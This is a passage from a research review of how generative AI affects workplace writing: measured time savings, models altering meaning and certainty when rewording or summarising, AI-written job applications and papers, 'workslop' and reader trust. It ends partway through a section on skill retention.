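The estimates look fairly consistent when they are set side by side.

| Evidence | Whose time | How researchers measured it | Saving per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot experiment, 2026 update | Everyone with a licence | Software logs, email only | 1.4 hours |
| Copilot experiment, 2026 update | People who used Copilot | Software logs, email only | About 2 hours |
| Bick and colleagues, November 2024 | American users of generative AI | Workers' estimates | 2.2 hours |
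| Bick and colleagues, November 2024 | All American workers | Workers' estimates | About half an hour |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Danish users in 11 occupations | Workers' estimates | About 1 hour |
| Bank of Korea | Korean workers | Workers' estimates | About 1.5 hours |
| UK Government Digital Service | Civil servants with Copilot | Workers' estimates | 2.2 hours |

The Copilot logs do not confirm the surveys, because the logs measure a cut in email time and the surveys cover the whole job. If a worker spends two hours less on email but one hour more checking summaries in another window, the log records two hours saved, while an accurate survey answer would be one. Another worker may also save time on spreadsheets, which the email figure does not include.

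People also misjudge how much time AI saves them. In 2025, the research group METR timed 16 experienced programmers on 246 tasks and randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each one. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent. Afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 percent, but they had taken 19 percent longer. The slowdown was measured with the tools of early 2025, and programmers now have much better ones. Their misjudgment is harder to dismiss because it concerns people rather than the tools.

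Part of the reason may be that waiting for a model to write feels different from writing. Someone who spends ten minutes asking for five versions of a paragraph, reading them and choosing one types very little, and may remember the task as quick. Routine emails are shorter and more familiar than programming tasks, so people may judge the time they take more accurately, but no experiment has compared workers' estimates with measured times for rewording.

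Workers can also understate the time they save. Some hide their use of AI or forget small uses, such as rephrasing a sentence in Outlook. A worker who believes that her employer will raise her targets also has a reason to report a smaller saving. These errors offset some of the overestimation in the figures above, though the experiment with programmers suggests that overestimation from enthusiasm is the larger problem.

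Logs don't depend on anyone's opinion, but they measure activity in a program, not work. The Copilot experiment, for example, defined concentration time as blocks of at least 30 minutes in the working day without any activity in Outlook. This time rose by 1.4 hours a week among people with a licence, almost exactly as much as their email time fell. That is partly a matter of definition, because less time in Outlook leaves more room for blocks without it. Someone could also spend such a block on a break rather than on work.

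### Where the freed time goes

The Copilot logs show where part of the saved time went. Among people with a licence, time spent on email outside normal working hours fell by about 18 minutes a week, nearly a quarter of the total fall of 1.3 hours. Pay and contracted hours would not reflect this reduction. These people did not spend more time in meetings or answer more emails, and their time in Word did not clearly increase. The logs can't show how they used the remaining hour.

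Workers in Denmark and Korea gave conflicting accounts of how they used the time they saved. Humlum and Vestergaard's Danish respondents said more than 80 percent of it went into other work, and fewer than 10 percent said they took more breaks or leisure. Korean workers said they spent most of it on leisure. The countries differ in working hours and in relations between staff and managers, and the question differed between the surveys. Danish workers may also have been reluctant to admit to extra breaks, or may have counted doing the same task more slowly as work.

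Even if the Danish answers are accurate, spending the saved time on other work doesn't always increase output. A personnel officer who saves an hour on letters might use it to interview another candidate, which her employer would notice. Or she might reread the letters, answer messages sooner, or help a colleague with a form, which are useful but which few firms measure. She may also produce more text, as the heavy users in the study by Counts and his colleagues seem to do. Other people then spend time reading it and may have to correct the model's mistakes, which offsets part of her saving.

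The employer also affects what happens to the saved time. In the Copilot experiment, people received a tool and kept the same duties, since very few firms in 2023 had worked out how to reorganise jobs around it. An hour a week, spread over a dozen small gaps, is hard for a manager to use. Ten people who each save an hour free a quarter of a post only if someone reassigns their duties, and a firm that does so may cut the post instead of raising anyone's pay. Without such changes, each worker decides how to use her spare minutes, and the firm benefits only from those she spends on its work.

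## Does a reworded text still say what its author meant?

When several phrasings would fit, a model rewriting a passage tends to choose a common one. It can easily drop small words such as "probably" and "if", because the sentence reads just as well without them. For example, a surveyor might write, "The roof should last another five years if you clear the gutters every autumn," and a model might reword this as "The roof is in good condition and should last another five years." The owner no longer learns that the estimate depends on clearing the gutters, and the surveyor now vouches for the roof's condition, which the original never mentioned.

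Researchers don't know why models lean in particular directions. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, tested whether a model strengthens the claims it already agrees with, and found no meaningful correlation. They suggest that models may have picked up the habits of certain kinds of writing, such as the confident tone of science news, or that later training on human ratings may have rewarded text that sounds decisive. Their experiments can't distinguish between these two explanations.

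### An experiment with essay writers

Abdulhai and colleagues had 100 Americans, native English speakers, write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 people to write without a language model and let the other 55 use GPT-4o mini, a small model, however they liked.

About half of the participants with access to a language model used it lightly. They had it write less than 40 percent of the essay or asked it only for information and advice, and some refused to let it write anything. The other half had it generate much of the text. The researchers sorted participants into these groups by checking their self-reports against their chat logs.

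GPT-4o then classified each essay as for, against or neutral. The proportion of neutral essays was 69 percent higher, in relative terms, among heavy users than among people without the model. Heavy users also rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice than unaided writers did, but they were just as satisfied with the result and found the writing just as hard. Light users' answers and essays resembled those of the unaided group.

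The neutral essays are weaker evidence than they look. The study assigned access to the model at random, but participants chose how heavily to use it. People without a firm opinion about money may have used the model more, and might have written neutral essays anyway. Heavy users also had the model draft their essays, whereas most office workers who ask for rewording have already decided what to say.

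### Essays from 2021

The second test by Abdulhai and colleagues is closer to rewording. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, 86 university students wrote essays for or against self-driving cars, received comments from an expert, and revised their drafts. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku so they could compare each model's revision with the student's.

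To measure changes in meaning, the researchers used software that turns a text into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Texts with similar content get similar numbers, so the distance between a draft and its revision shows roughly how far the content has moved. The students' revisions moved their essays a short way in many directions, while the models' revisions moved them further and mostly in the same direction, into a region that contained no student's essay. In the examples the researchers read, the models' revisions often made the essays more supportive of self-driving cars.

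The models also replaced more of the students' vocabulary than the students did when revising their own work. On a scale where 0 means identical word use, the students' revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3. Claude, which changed the meaning least, averaged 0.48 when asked for a general revision. All three models cut pronouns by 40 to 60 percent, and their revisions used fewer arguments from personal experience and more based on logic and statistics.

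#### How much the instruction mattered

The models received one of five instructions: revise the essay generally, revise it minimally, correct its grammar, expand it, or complete it from its first paragraph. Expanding and completing changed the meaning most. The "minimal" revisions also changed it a lot, but for these the model was told to rewrite the essay and keep to a similar word count, which is not a request for light editing.

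Correcting grammar changed the essays much less. Without the expert's comments, Gemini moved the essays about nine times as far under the "minimal" instruction as under the grammar instruction, and GPT-5 mini moved them about five times as far. Adding the comments roughly tripled the effect of the grammar instruction. Many of the comments concerned claims and evidence, so the models were told to fix only the grammar but were also given criticism of the argument.

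Even so, a grammar edit could reverse a writer's point. One student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and concluded that perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars. Claude's version said that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" but still concluded, without the "perhaps", that America was not ready.

#### What the distances can show

Van Nuenen (2026) used the same embedding software in *Voice Under Revision* and reached the opposite conclusion, that language models had changed mainly the form of the stories they rewrote and not their content. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote 300 personal stories, and the average similarity between the stories and their rewrites was 0.84 to 0.90, compared with 0.22 for unrelated texts.

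The two studies use different baselines. A model's rewrite looks very faithful when compared with an unrelated text, but looks like a large change when compared with the author's own revision. Neither result shows whether a particular condition or hedge was kept, because a long letter that loses one "if" is still very similar to the original. Checking that requires comparing individual claims.

Abdulhai and colleagues also compared 9,000 reviews of scientific papers that detection software had classed as model-written with 9,000 human reviews of the same papers. Scores in the model-written reviews were about 0.3 points higher on average, and the comments dealt less with clarity and more with reproducibility. The model wrote these reviews rather than rewording a person's draft, and the software can make mistakes. But senior colleagues could see the reviewers' names, so the reviewers had a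 good reason to make sure their reviews said what they meant.

### Claims that become more certain, or less

Belem and colleagues had five models, most of them fairly small, paraphrase single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. GPT-5.4 mini then judged whether the original or the paraphrase sounded more certain. The models changed the certainty of 38 to 64 percent of the scientific findings and 24 to 38 percent of the radiology sentences. Most of the models were at least one and a half times as likely to raise the certainty as to lower it. One radiologist had listed lung disease as a possible explanation for something on a scan, and the paraphrase gave it as the cause.

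These figures depend on a subtle judgment, and people who rated a sample of the pairs often disagreed with each other, though GPT-5.4 mini matched their average verdict better than a typical rater did. The rates were lower in longer texts. When models reworked whole abstracts, the certainty of 15 to 25 percent of claims changed, and in whole radiology reports only 2 to 5 percent of sentences changed.

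Hedging words such as "may" and "possibly" also became 23 percent less common in published machine-learning abstracts after language models arrived, according to *SciZoom* (2026). One would expect such a drop if many researchers were having models polish their abstracts, though styles in scientific writing also change for other reasons.

Some models weaken an author's claims when asked to make a text hold up under peer review. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, had 12 models rewrite 77 paragraphs from computer science papers that appeared before ChatGPT. Given that request, GPT-6 Astra weakened or narrowed 38 percent of the claims and withdrew another 8 percent, while Claude Opus 5.5 weakened 12 percent and withdrew almost none. In a separate comparison, models asked only to polish weakened 3 to 11 percent of claims and added no more unsupported caveats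 than the authors had.

The two studies are compatible, because these rates count claims that a model softened or withdrew, not claims it strengthened. Together they suggest that the direction of the change depends on what the writer asks for. A manager who asks a model to make her report "read better" may lose some of its caution, while one who asks for a report that nobody can criticise may get weaker claims than she intended.

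### Summaries that claim too much

A summary has to leave things out, and what it leaves out is often the limits on a finding. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, checked 4,900 summaries by ten models for three ways of broadening a result:

- dropping the group or number it applied to, so that a result about some patients becomes one about patients in general
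- turning "was" into "is", so that a result about one sample becomes a standing truth
- turning a finding into a recommendation.

One study found that two doses of a diabetes drug controlled young people's blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks. Llama 3.3's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for the group.

For 100 medical articles, Peters and Chin-Yee compared the models' summaries with ones that experts had written for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries. The researchers checked only whether the original article had stated the broader conclusions, not whether they were justified. Some probably were, but a reader who sees only the summary can't tell which.

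Current systems still overstate their evidence. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) tested seven systems that search for documents and write a report with citations, and checked each report's main conclusions against all the documents it cited. About a quarter of GPT-5.6 Sol's conclusions were materially stronger than the evidence, as were about half of Claude Opus 5.5's and at least 85 percent of Gemini Deep Research's. A model scored the conclusions, and a human annotator agreed with only 62 percent of its flags, so the ranking is probably more reliable than the percentages.

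Part of the cause was that two of the systems worked mostly from search results and rarely opened the pages they cited. GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19 percent of the pages it cited and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2 percent, so they may never have seen the qualifications further down the page. An office worker who pastes in a full report avoids this problem, but one who asks an assistant to look things up may not.

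A summary can be pleasant to read and contain no invented facts, and still apply a result to far more people than the original researchers studied. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) lists three reasons some researchers consider summarising largely solved: people tend to prefer models' summaries to human ones, models acting as judges do too, and models' summaries contain fewer invented facts. It questions this evidence, partly because models may favour text like their own. Even if all three observations are right, they don't rule out overstatement.

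### Texts that grow alike

If a model pulls every text towards its usual phrasing, texts by different people should become more similar. Van Nuenen measured 13 features of style in the rewritten stories, including sentence length, commas and contractions such as "can't". When given a general request to improve the story, all three models shifted each feature in the same direction. Contractions fell by 31 percent on average and commas rose by 67 percent. Asking a model to "rewrite" the story, without "improve", made almost no difference.

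The rewrites were also hard to trace to their authors. Van Nuenen matched each rewrite to whichever of 300 original stories was closest in style. The match was correct for 14 percent of GPT-5.4's rewrites but for fewer than 2 percent of Claude's and Gemini's. Random guessing would be correct 0.3 percent of the time.

Some of these changes affect meaning as well as style. The models used fewer words like "because" and "therefore" and more abstract nouns like "situation" and "realization". If the same happens in office writing, a reworded complaint might state its conclusion without the reasons for it.

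Personal stories are an extreme case, however. Transcripts of speech changed most, and recollections that were already fairly formal changed least, so a business report would probably lose less. *Large language models reshape the language of science* (2025) finds that differences between Chinese authors and native English speakers persist after polishing, even though polishing moves scientific abstracts in one common direction, towards more sophisticated words and simpler sentences.

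### Telling the model to keep the meaning

The obvious remedy is a more careful instruction, and researchers have tested several.

| Study | What the instruction asked for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| van Nuenen | Keep the author's voice and emotional tone | Changes in style shrank by 32 percent but mostly kept their direction |
| Belem and colleagues | Keep the meaning, add nothing and keep the degree of certainty | The share of paraphrased findings with altered certainty fell from 51 to 40 percent |
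| Peters and Chin-Yee | Introduce no inaccuracies into a summary | The odds of a broad conclusion nearly doubled |
| Liao and colleagues | Make the paragraph scientifically accurate | GPT-6 Astra added about 80 percent as many unsupported caveats as when asked to prepare for peer review |
| Singha Roy and colleagues | Match conclusions to the evidence, with the full documents supplied | The share of materially overstated conclusions fell from 29 to 12 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 61 to 25 percent for Claude Sonnet 5 |

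Instructions that name a small task seem to work better than those that name a quality. "Correct the grammar" and "polish this" limit what the model does, whereas "be accurate" prompts it to reconsider the claims. Van Nuenen also found that telling models to keep the author's voice did more to limit what they added, such as emotional words, than to protect what they tended to remove, such as "I" and "my". One story became more literary when Claude was told to preserve its author's voice.

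### Approving each change

A program can mark every difference between the old text and the new one and let the author accept or reject each change. This should help with a grammar correction, where the marks are few and a lost "not" stands out. It is less useful when the model has rewritten every sentence, because nearly everything is marked and the author has to compare two whole texts, which takes up time she was trying to save. None of the experiments above had authors approve changes one by one, so they don't show how many unwanted changes this would catch. The Argentinian office workers mostly pasted in the assistant's whole answer, which suggests that many people wouldn't look closely unless the program made them.

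### Newer models

Newer models have not reliably solved the problem. In Peters and Chin-Yee's tests, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 overgeneralised more than older models from the same companies, while no version of Claude differed significantly from the original texts. Among the GPT models that Liao and colleagues tested, the newest added the most unsupported caveats. Larger models did somewhat better in tests by Belem and colleagues, who compared the smallest and largest models from three companies on two tasks. The largest changed the certainty less often in five of the six comparisons, though in one of those five the difference was less than two percentage points. Even the largest models altered the certainty of 46 to 70 percent of the findings they rewrote as news.

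OpenAI's recent models may err in a different direction, toward caution. GPT-5.6 overstated least in the research reports, and GPT-6 Astra hedged most in the rewritten paragraphs. A writer who wants to know what a model does to her text therefore has to learn how that particular model tends to err, and may have to learn this again after an update.

### Changes the author might welcome

Some changes of meaning correct a mistake. Liao and colleagues had two PhD students check 58 claims from GPT-6 Astra's rewrites against the full papers. The students agreed that the model had changed 48 of the claims, and that 28 of the changes were justified and 10 unnecessary. They considered all 20 changes justified where both thought the original claim overstated or wrong. The caveats that models added were less useful. Of the 60 caveats they checked, both students judged 36 redundant and only 16 warranted.

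Da Silva, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing*, found that editing by language models raised the weakest abstracts to about average quality and made the best ones worse. They measured features of the prose, such as how clearly a sentence shows who did what, but did not check whether the claims stayed the same.

Readers don't always agree on whether the meaning has changed. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), models reworded scientific claims under an instruction to keep the meaning. Annotators found changes of meaning uncommon but disagreed about which claims had changed. A text's author can best settle such cases, but Liao and colleagues relied on outside judges, and Abdulhai and colleagues did not ask the 2021 students whether they would have accepted the models' revisions.

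## What happens to readers when polished text becomes cheap?

Job applications illustrate Noy and Zhang's point that a written message used to be evidence of effort. An employer could once assume that an applicant whose letter discussed the actual vacancy had read the advertisement and probably wanted the job. Economists call such evidence a signal. In Michael Spence's 1973 theory, a signal is useful only if it is harder for weak candidates to send than for strong ones, because otherwise everybody would send it.

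With a language model, anyone can produce a well-written letter with almost no effort, so readers should receive more letters and learn less about the sender from each one. But the better writing could also help readers. In *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires*, van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton (2023) call this possibility the "clarity view". On this view, good writing matters because it lets the reader see the facts, so a tool that improves the writing gives the reader more information.

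### Research papers

Scientific papers are the best-measured case, because public archives record who posted what and when, and peer reviewers separately judge quality. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024.

The researchers had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared how often each word appeared in the two versions. They used the differences to build a detector that estimated whether a later abstract was written with a model's help. They counted an author as an adopter from the first paper the detector flagged. They then compared adopters' monthly output before and after that date with the output of similar authors whose papers it never flagged. They left out the main fields of AI research, which were growing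 quickly anyway.

The table shows how much adopters' output rose relative to that of the other authors. The two right-hand columns are based on guesses, from names and institutions, about who was writing in a second language.

| Archive | All adopters | Asian names, institutions in Asia | Caucasian names, institutions in English-speaking countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, mathematics and computer science | 36.2% | 37.7% | 23.7% |
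| Biology | 52.9% | 89.3% | 40.0% |
| Social sciences, law and humanities | 59.8% | 88.9% | 46.2% |

The larger gains for people likely to be writing in a second language fit the idea that writing had been holding them back. The size of the gains is less certain. People count as adopters once the detector flags one of their papers, which is more likely during a productive spell, when they would have posted more papers anyway. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge this problem and don't claim to have shown cause and effect. Their detector also misses authors who heavily edit a model's output.

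#### Complex prose and good research

Kusumegi and colleagues also tested whether sophisticated prose still accompanied good research. They scored each paper's complexity by the length of its sentences and words, and treated publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024 as a mark of quality. Papers with more complex prose were more likely to be published if they showed no sign of AI help, but less likely if they had AI help. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 papers submitted to a leading machine-learning conference followed the same pattern.

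Long words and sentences don't make writing good, and some reviewers may have marked papers down for sounding like ChatGPT. Careless authors may also be overrepresented among the flagged papers, since careful ones edit the traces away. But an editor who doesn't know which papers had help can no longer learn much from the prose. Kusumegi and colleagues expect editors to rely more on an author's reputation and university, which would reverse some of the gains made by authors outside well-known institutions.

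#### Papers that passed review

Preprints show how much researchers write, but not whether journals accept it. *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance* (Filimonovic, Rutzer and Wunsch, 2026) tracked peer-reviewed articles in economics, psychology and other social sciences from 2019 to 2025. Of 65 words that earlier studies had linked to AI text, such as "delve" and "tapestry", it used the 12 whose use had at least tripled between 2021 and 2025. It classified researchers as AI-assisted writers if these words became more common in their titles and abstracts after ChatGPT's release. It then matched 53,709 such researchers with the same number of similar researchers without that change.

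The AI-assisted writers published 19 percent more than the others in 2023, 42 percent more in 2024 and 72 percent more in 2025. Researchers in the sample had averaged 0.64 papers in 2022, so 72 percent more is about one extra paper every two years.

The average prestige of the journals they published in, based on citations, rose by only about 1 percent. In 2025 an author's best journal of the year was 5 percent more prestigious than it would otherwise have been, and the worst was 3 percent less. Publishing more papers widens the gap between best and worst through luck alone. When Filimonovic and colleagues held the number of papers constant, the gain for the best journal was 2.8 percent, and the decline for the worst was too small to rule out chance.

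The number of articles in the top 5 percent of journals rose even faster than in the rest, by 81 percent against 71, which is some evidence against the fear that AI mainly adds weak papers. But these figures come from comparing two groups of researchers, and leading journals print a limited number of articles, so some of the gain may have displaced other people's work. The study also includes only accepted papers. A weak manuscript that three journals reject may take up the time of half a dozen reviewers and never appear in the data.

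### Job applications

Employers reading applications have less time than journal reviewers and usually know less about the writer. Two studies of online job markets seem to conflict on whether writing help makes the employer's choice easier or harder.

#### A tool that corrects mistakes

In June and July 2021, van Inwegen and colleagues ran an experiment with 480,948 people signing up to a large online market for freelance work. Each had to write a short profile that served as a CV. For a randomly chosen half, a writing tool that predated ChatGPT underlined mistakes in what they had written and suggested corrections.

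The tool mostly helped the worst spellers. About 3.1 percent of jobseekers without it found work on the site in their first month, compared with about 3.3 percent of those with it, a relative increase of 8 percent. Employers rated the workers they hired from both groups almost identically, at about 8.84 out of 10. If clean prose had been a signal of ability, employers who relied on it should have ended up with worse workers and given them lower ratings. Van Inwegen and colleagues conclude that the corrections made it easier for employers to see what the jobseekers could do.

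#### A tool that writes the application

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, reach a gloomier conclusion using data from Freelancer.com, where programmers bid for small jobs and send a short proposal with each bid. They studied 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs between January 2021 and July 2024. A language model scored the proposals on nine criteria, five for how well the proposal fitted the particular job and four for general matters such as clear English and relevant experience.

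Before ChatGPT, employers cared a lot about how well a proposal fit the job. On jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, a fit score one standard deviation higher gave an applicant the same advantage as a price about $26 lower. By the spring of 2024, that advantage had fallen to about $15. Before ChatGPT, applicants who spent longer on a proposal also tended to score higher and were more likely to complete the job well. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, those that took longer scored lower.

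The average number of applications per job also rose, from 29 before ChatGPT to 63 afterwards. Galdin and Silbert estimate from employers' clicks that employers considered about 12 applications per job in the earlier period and 17 in the later one, so most of the additional applications probably went unread.

Galdin and Silbert modeled the market using data from before ChatGPT, then removed written proposals to see who loses when they reveal nothing. Programmers in the top fifth for ability got 19 percent fewer jobs, and those in the bottom fifth got 14 percent more. Average pay fell by 5 percent, partly because able programmers charge more and could no longer use proposals to show their ability. Employers were about as well off as before because lower prices made up for weaker hires. The simulation treats proposals as worthless, whereas in the real market they had lost much, but not all,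 of their value.

#### Why the results differ

The tools did different things. The 2021 tool corrected the jobseeker's own account of her skills, so the facts still came from her. A tool that reads the advertisement and writes a matching proposal produces the tailoring that employers had taken as proof of interest. Galdin and Silbert's scores support this explanation. Before ChatGPT, employers paid more for proposals that fitted the job, but clear English and the other general qualities had no detectable effect.

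The text was different too. A tailored proposal was evidence of effort on a particular job, but a tidy profile never was, because the same one goes out with every application. The 2021 experiment also gave the tool to only half of the newcomers, so employers had little reason to change how they read profiles. Van Inwegen and colleagues note that they couldn't measure whether the people they helped took jobs from others.

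Both results can therefore be right. An applicant who asks a model to fix the grammar in her letter probably helps the employer, but if she asks it to make the letter sound as though she has studied the company when she hasn't, she makes other applicants' letters a little less believable.

#### What employers look at instead

*Signaling in the Age of AI* examines the same site in the months around the launch of its AI tool in April 2023. The correlation between how closely a letter matched the job and whether the employer contacted the applicant fell by 52 percent. It also fell for letters written without the tool, since employers couldn't tell which letters the tool had written. It fell more among employers who had hired recently, perhaps because they noticed that the letters had changed.

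These employers relied more on the applicant's record on the site. The correlation between an applicant's reputation score and being contacted rose by 22 percent. Newcomers have no record, so this probably makes it harder for them to get started. A record may also be a poor substitute for a good proposal. Galdin and Silbert estimate that everything an employer could see about an applicant other than the proposal explained only about 3 percent of the differences in ability.

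Total hiring and pay on the site did not detectably change in the five months after the launch. That is a short period, and the number of hires doesn't show whether employers picked the right people. Most applicants sent the tool's letter almost unchanged, but the same person was more likely to get an offer when they spent longer editing.

### Workslop

Colleagues can't ignore each other's documents as easily as an employer can skip job applications. In a September 2025 *Harvard Business Review* article, *AI-Generated “Workslop” Is Destroying Productivity*, Niederhoffer, Kellerman and colleagues gave the name "workslop" to AI output that looks finished but leaves the real work to the recipient. It might be a long report that never reaches a conclusion, or a summary that omits the point the reader needed.

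BetterUp and the Stanford Social Media Lab surveyed 1,150 full-time American desk workers online, and about 40 percent said they had received workslop in the previous month. According to The Decoder's *AI-generated "workslop" is costing companies millions and hurting team morale, study finds*, respondents estimated that 15.4 percent of the work content they received was workslop. The Next Web's *Harvard Business Review warns AI ‘workslop’ is rotting companies from the inside* reports that they spent an average of one hour and 56 minutes dealing with each incident, and that the researchers used this time and respondents' salaries to calculate a cost of $186 a month per worker.

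BetterUp, the sponsor, sells coaching, and its *Workslop is the new busywork. And it’s costing millions* puts the survey results next to an advertisement that presents the company's platform as a remedy. The company benefits if the problem looks large, though that doesn't make the results wrong. Its pages are also careless with details, and one of them, *The hidden cost of AI “workslop”*, gives the sample as 1,004.

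The cost estimate is the weakest of the figures. Alex Liebscher, one of the researchers, told AB magazine that the two hours are only about 20 minutes more than people would have spent if the sender hadn't used AI. If the $186 covers the whole two hours, as it seems to, AI accounts for about a sixth of it, or roughly $32 a month. BetterUp's other headline figure, a loss of $9 million a year for a company of 10,000, matches the $186 only if that amount applies just to the four in ten workers who receive workslop.

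Respondents also had to judge whether a model had produced the bad work. People probably did some of it without AI, and good work that a colleague had done with AI would have gone unreported.

Senders' own answers are harder to dismiss, since few people would falsely admit to sending poor work. Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025) reported that 18 percent of those who used AI at work admitted sending content that was unhelpful, low-effort or low-quality. *Why People Create AI “Workslop”* (Niederhoffer, Robichaux and Hancock, 2026), a later analysis of the survey, puts the share who did so at least some of the time at 53 percent. The figures presumably differ because occasional lapses were counted more strictly in one than in the other. Robichaux is BetterUp's chief executive.

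The later article places more blame on managers than on senders. Respondents said they sent poor work mainly because they had too much to do, and 41 percent said their leaders had encouraged them to use AI but had not given them detailed instructions. An employee in that position can satisfy her boss by producing a document with AI, whether or not anyone needs it.

#### What colleagues expect

The strongest evidence on what recipients mind comes from Microsoft, which also has a commercial interest in AI but wasn't selling a remedy for workslop in this study. In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026) asked 1,534 Microsoft employees what counts as good or bad practice when a coworker uses AI on work that reaches them. Almost a thousand answered in their own words.

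Sixty-four percent of them expected the sender to read and check the work first. Nearly 19 percent complained that careless senders save themselves time by leaving more work for the reader. One objected to colleagues who make him "do more work understanding what they're sending than they spent creating it". Another said a coworker had AI summarise a document he had written, then asked him whether the summary was correct. According to the few who mentioned it, a note saying that the text came from AI and needs checking didn't help, because the sender is still openly leaving the checking to the recipient.

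These percentages count only people who raised a point unprompted, so many others may agree with it. The survey shows what annoys people at one technology company but doesn't measure how often it happens.

The respondents also described looking for signs of AI. About 15 percent wrote about output that nobody had reviewed or about telltale signs such as stock phrases and long dashes, and some said they trusted the sender less afterwards. In *The Fabricated Front*, Van Nuenen, Sachdeva and Chopra (2026) studied 1,250 interview transcripts and identified five things that AI can hide in workplace writing: whose view the words express, who can vouch for them, whether the writer is unsure, whether she was paying attention, and how much work she did. A clumsy first draft often shows where its writer was struggling, but after a model has smoothed it, the difficult paragraph reads as confidently as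 the easy ones.

Rewording is less likely than drafting to produce workslop, since the sender has already worked out what to say. But the recipient sees only the final text, and may not be able to tell whether a colleague spent an hour on an analysis and then had a model tidy the prose, or pasted in the question and sent the answer.

### Do readers trust a text less after AI has altered it?

Readers in a recent experiment rated unlabelled AI text no lower than human text, although readers say they dislike AI text. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026) took six real LinkedIn posts from before 2020 and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemma 3, a small Google model, refine each one under four different instructions. Then 214 LinkedIn users each rated one original and three altered posts without knowing that AI was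 involved.

On a five-point scale, altered posts scored 0.02 points higher for trustworthiness and 0.01 higher for transparency, meaning how openly a post showed what it was based on. Both differences could easily be due to chance. The uncertainty range for trustworthiness runs from a loss of about 0.09 points to a gain of 0.13, so a large average effect on trust is unlikely for posts like these.

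Readers then saw the same posts again and judged whether a human had written them. They were right 49 percent of the time, wrong 38 percent and undecided otherwise. They recognised two thirds of the human posts but only 43 percent of the altered ones, because when in doubt they assumed a person had written the post. Asking the model not to sound like AI didn't make the altered posts harder to identify. Readers identified 45 percent of those posts, against 39 percent when the model was simply asked to refine the post.

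The instruction did affect trust. Posts scored about 0.23 points higher when the model was told to fit them to LinkedIn and add an idea of its own than when it was told only to refine them. Readers had no way of knowing that the new idea came from the model. This is worrying for anyone who judges a text's content by how credible it seems, since posts with an invented addition were more convincing.

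#### The effect of suspicion

Joos and colleagues compare their result with earlier research in which readers did suspect AI. In a 2019 experiment, Jakesch and colleagues showed people profiles of Airbnb hosts, all written by humans. When readers believed they were seeing a mixture of human and AI writing, they trusted the profiles labelled as AI-written less. Li and Yang found in 2024 that a similar label did not significantly change how credible readers found news and misinformation. In the LinkedIn experiment, people who said they had judged posts by whether they sounded like AI gave the altered ones slightly lower ratings. The researchers didn't assign anyone to be suspicious, so this is only an association.

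If readers penalise suspected AI use more than the altered text itself, senders may be worse off disclosing a light edit that would usually go unnoticed. Choudhuri and colleagues cite research in which people who disclosed AI use were trusted less and seemed less competent. Yet twelve percent of the Microsoft respondents wanted colleagues to say when they had used AI and how much. Five percent thought special disclosure was unnecessary, some because AI use is now too ordinary to need explaining.

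The LinkedIn result may not apply inside an office. Joos and colleagues used only six posts and removed the writers' names, so readers were judging strangers. Coworkers know how each other write. The manager's colleague has read her blunt emails for years and may well notice when one gently asks whether the figures could be ready by noon. He might be glad of the better tone, or he might conclude that she didn't think he was worth two minutes of her own time. In the Microsoft survey, 6 percent objected to colleagues who hand personal communication to AI or use it to assess coworkers without telling them, and one gave a retirement note as an example of a message whose value lies in the attention the writer gives it. None of these experiments tested readers who knew the writer.

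## Do people who delegate writing keep the skill?

A manager who has a chatbot soften her difficult emails gets less practice at softening them herself. *Coach not crutch* (Lira, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) reports that many young Americans expect this kind of harm from AI. In its survey of 2,637 Americans aged 18 to 28, 79 percent agreed that AI makes people lazier and 62 percent agreed that it makes them learn less.

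The experiments on speed and quality measure how well a manager writes with the chatbot. They don't show whether she can still write as good an email without it as she could before she started using it, or whether she has learned something new from its versions, such as how to mention a missed deadline without giving offence. Only a test in which she writes without the chatbot can show either.

### Learning about a new topic with ChatGPT

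In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) tested what students remember after working with AI. In spring 2025, 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the US came to supervised computer rooms, where each was given one of three unfamiliar topics (blockchain, carbon capture or the gene-editing method CRISPR). They had up to 35 minutes to read about the topic and write an essay of about 500 words. In each time slot, the researchers randomly picked one of two rooms and let the students in it use AI, through a ChatGPT account running GPT-4o.

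Everyone then took a five-question test without help. About a week later, 205 of them came back for a ten-question test and another essay on the same topic, again without help. The researchers had not told them about these tasks in advance, and only 5 percent had looked anything up in the meantime.

Students without AI answered 56 percent of the questions correctly in the first test and 50 percent a week later. Students who could use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher at first and 3.9 points higher a week later. Both of their essays also got higher grades. The differences a week later are a little too small to rule out chance by the usual standard.

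Contractor and Reyes estimate that cheating explains about a fifth of the gain on the first test. Students who had been using AI were about 10 percentage points more likely to admit to getting unauthorised help during that test. Nobody admitted to cheating in the second session, and the supervisors caught nobody.

#### Tutoring and ghostwriting

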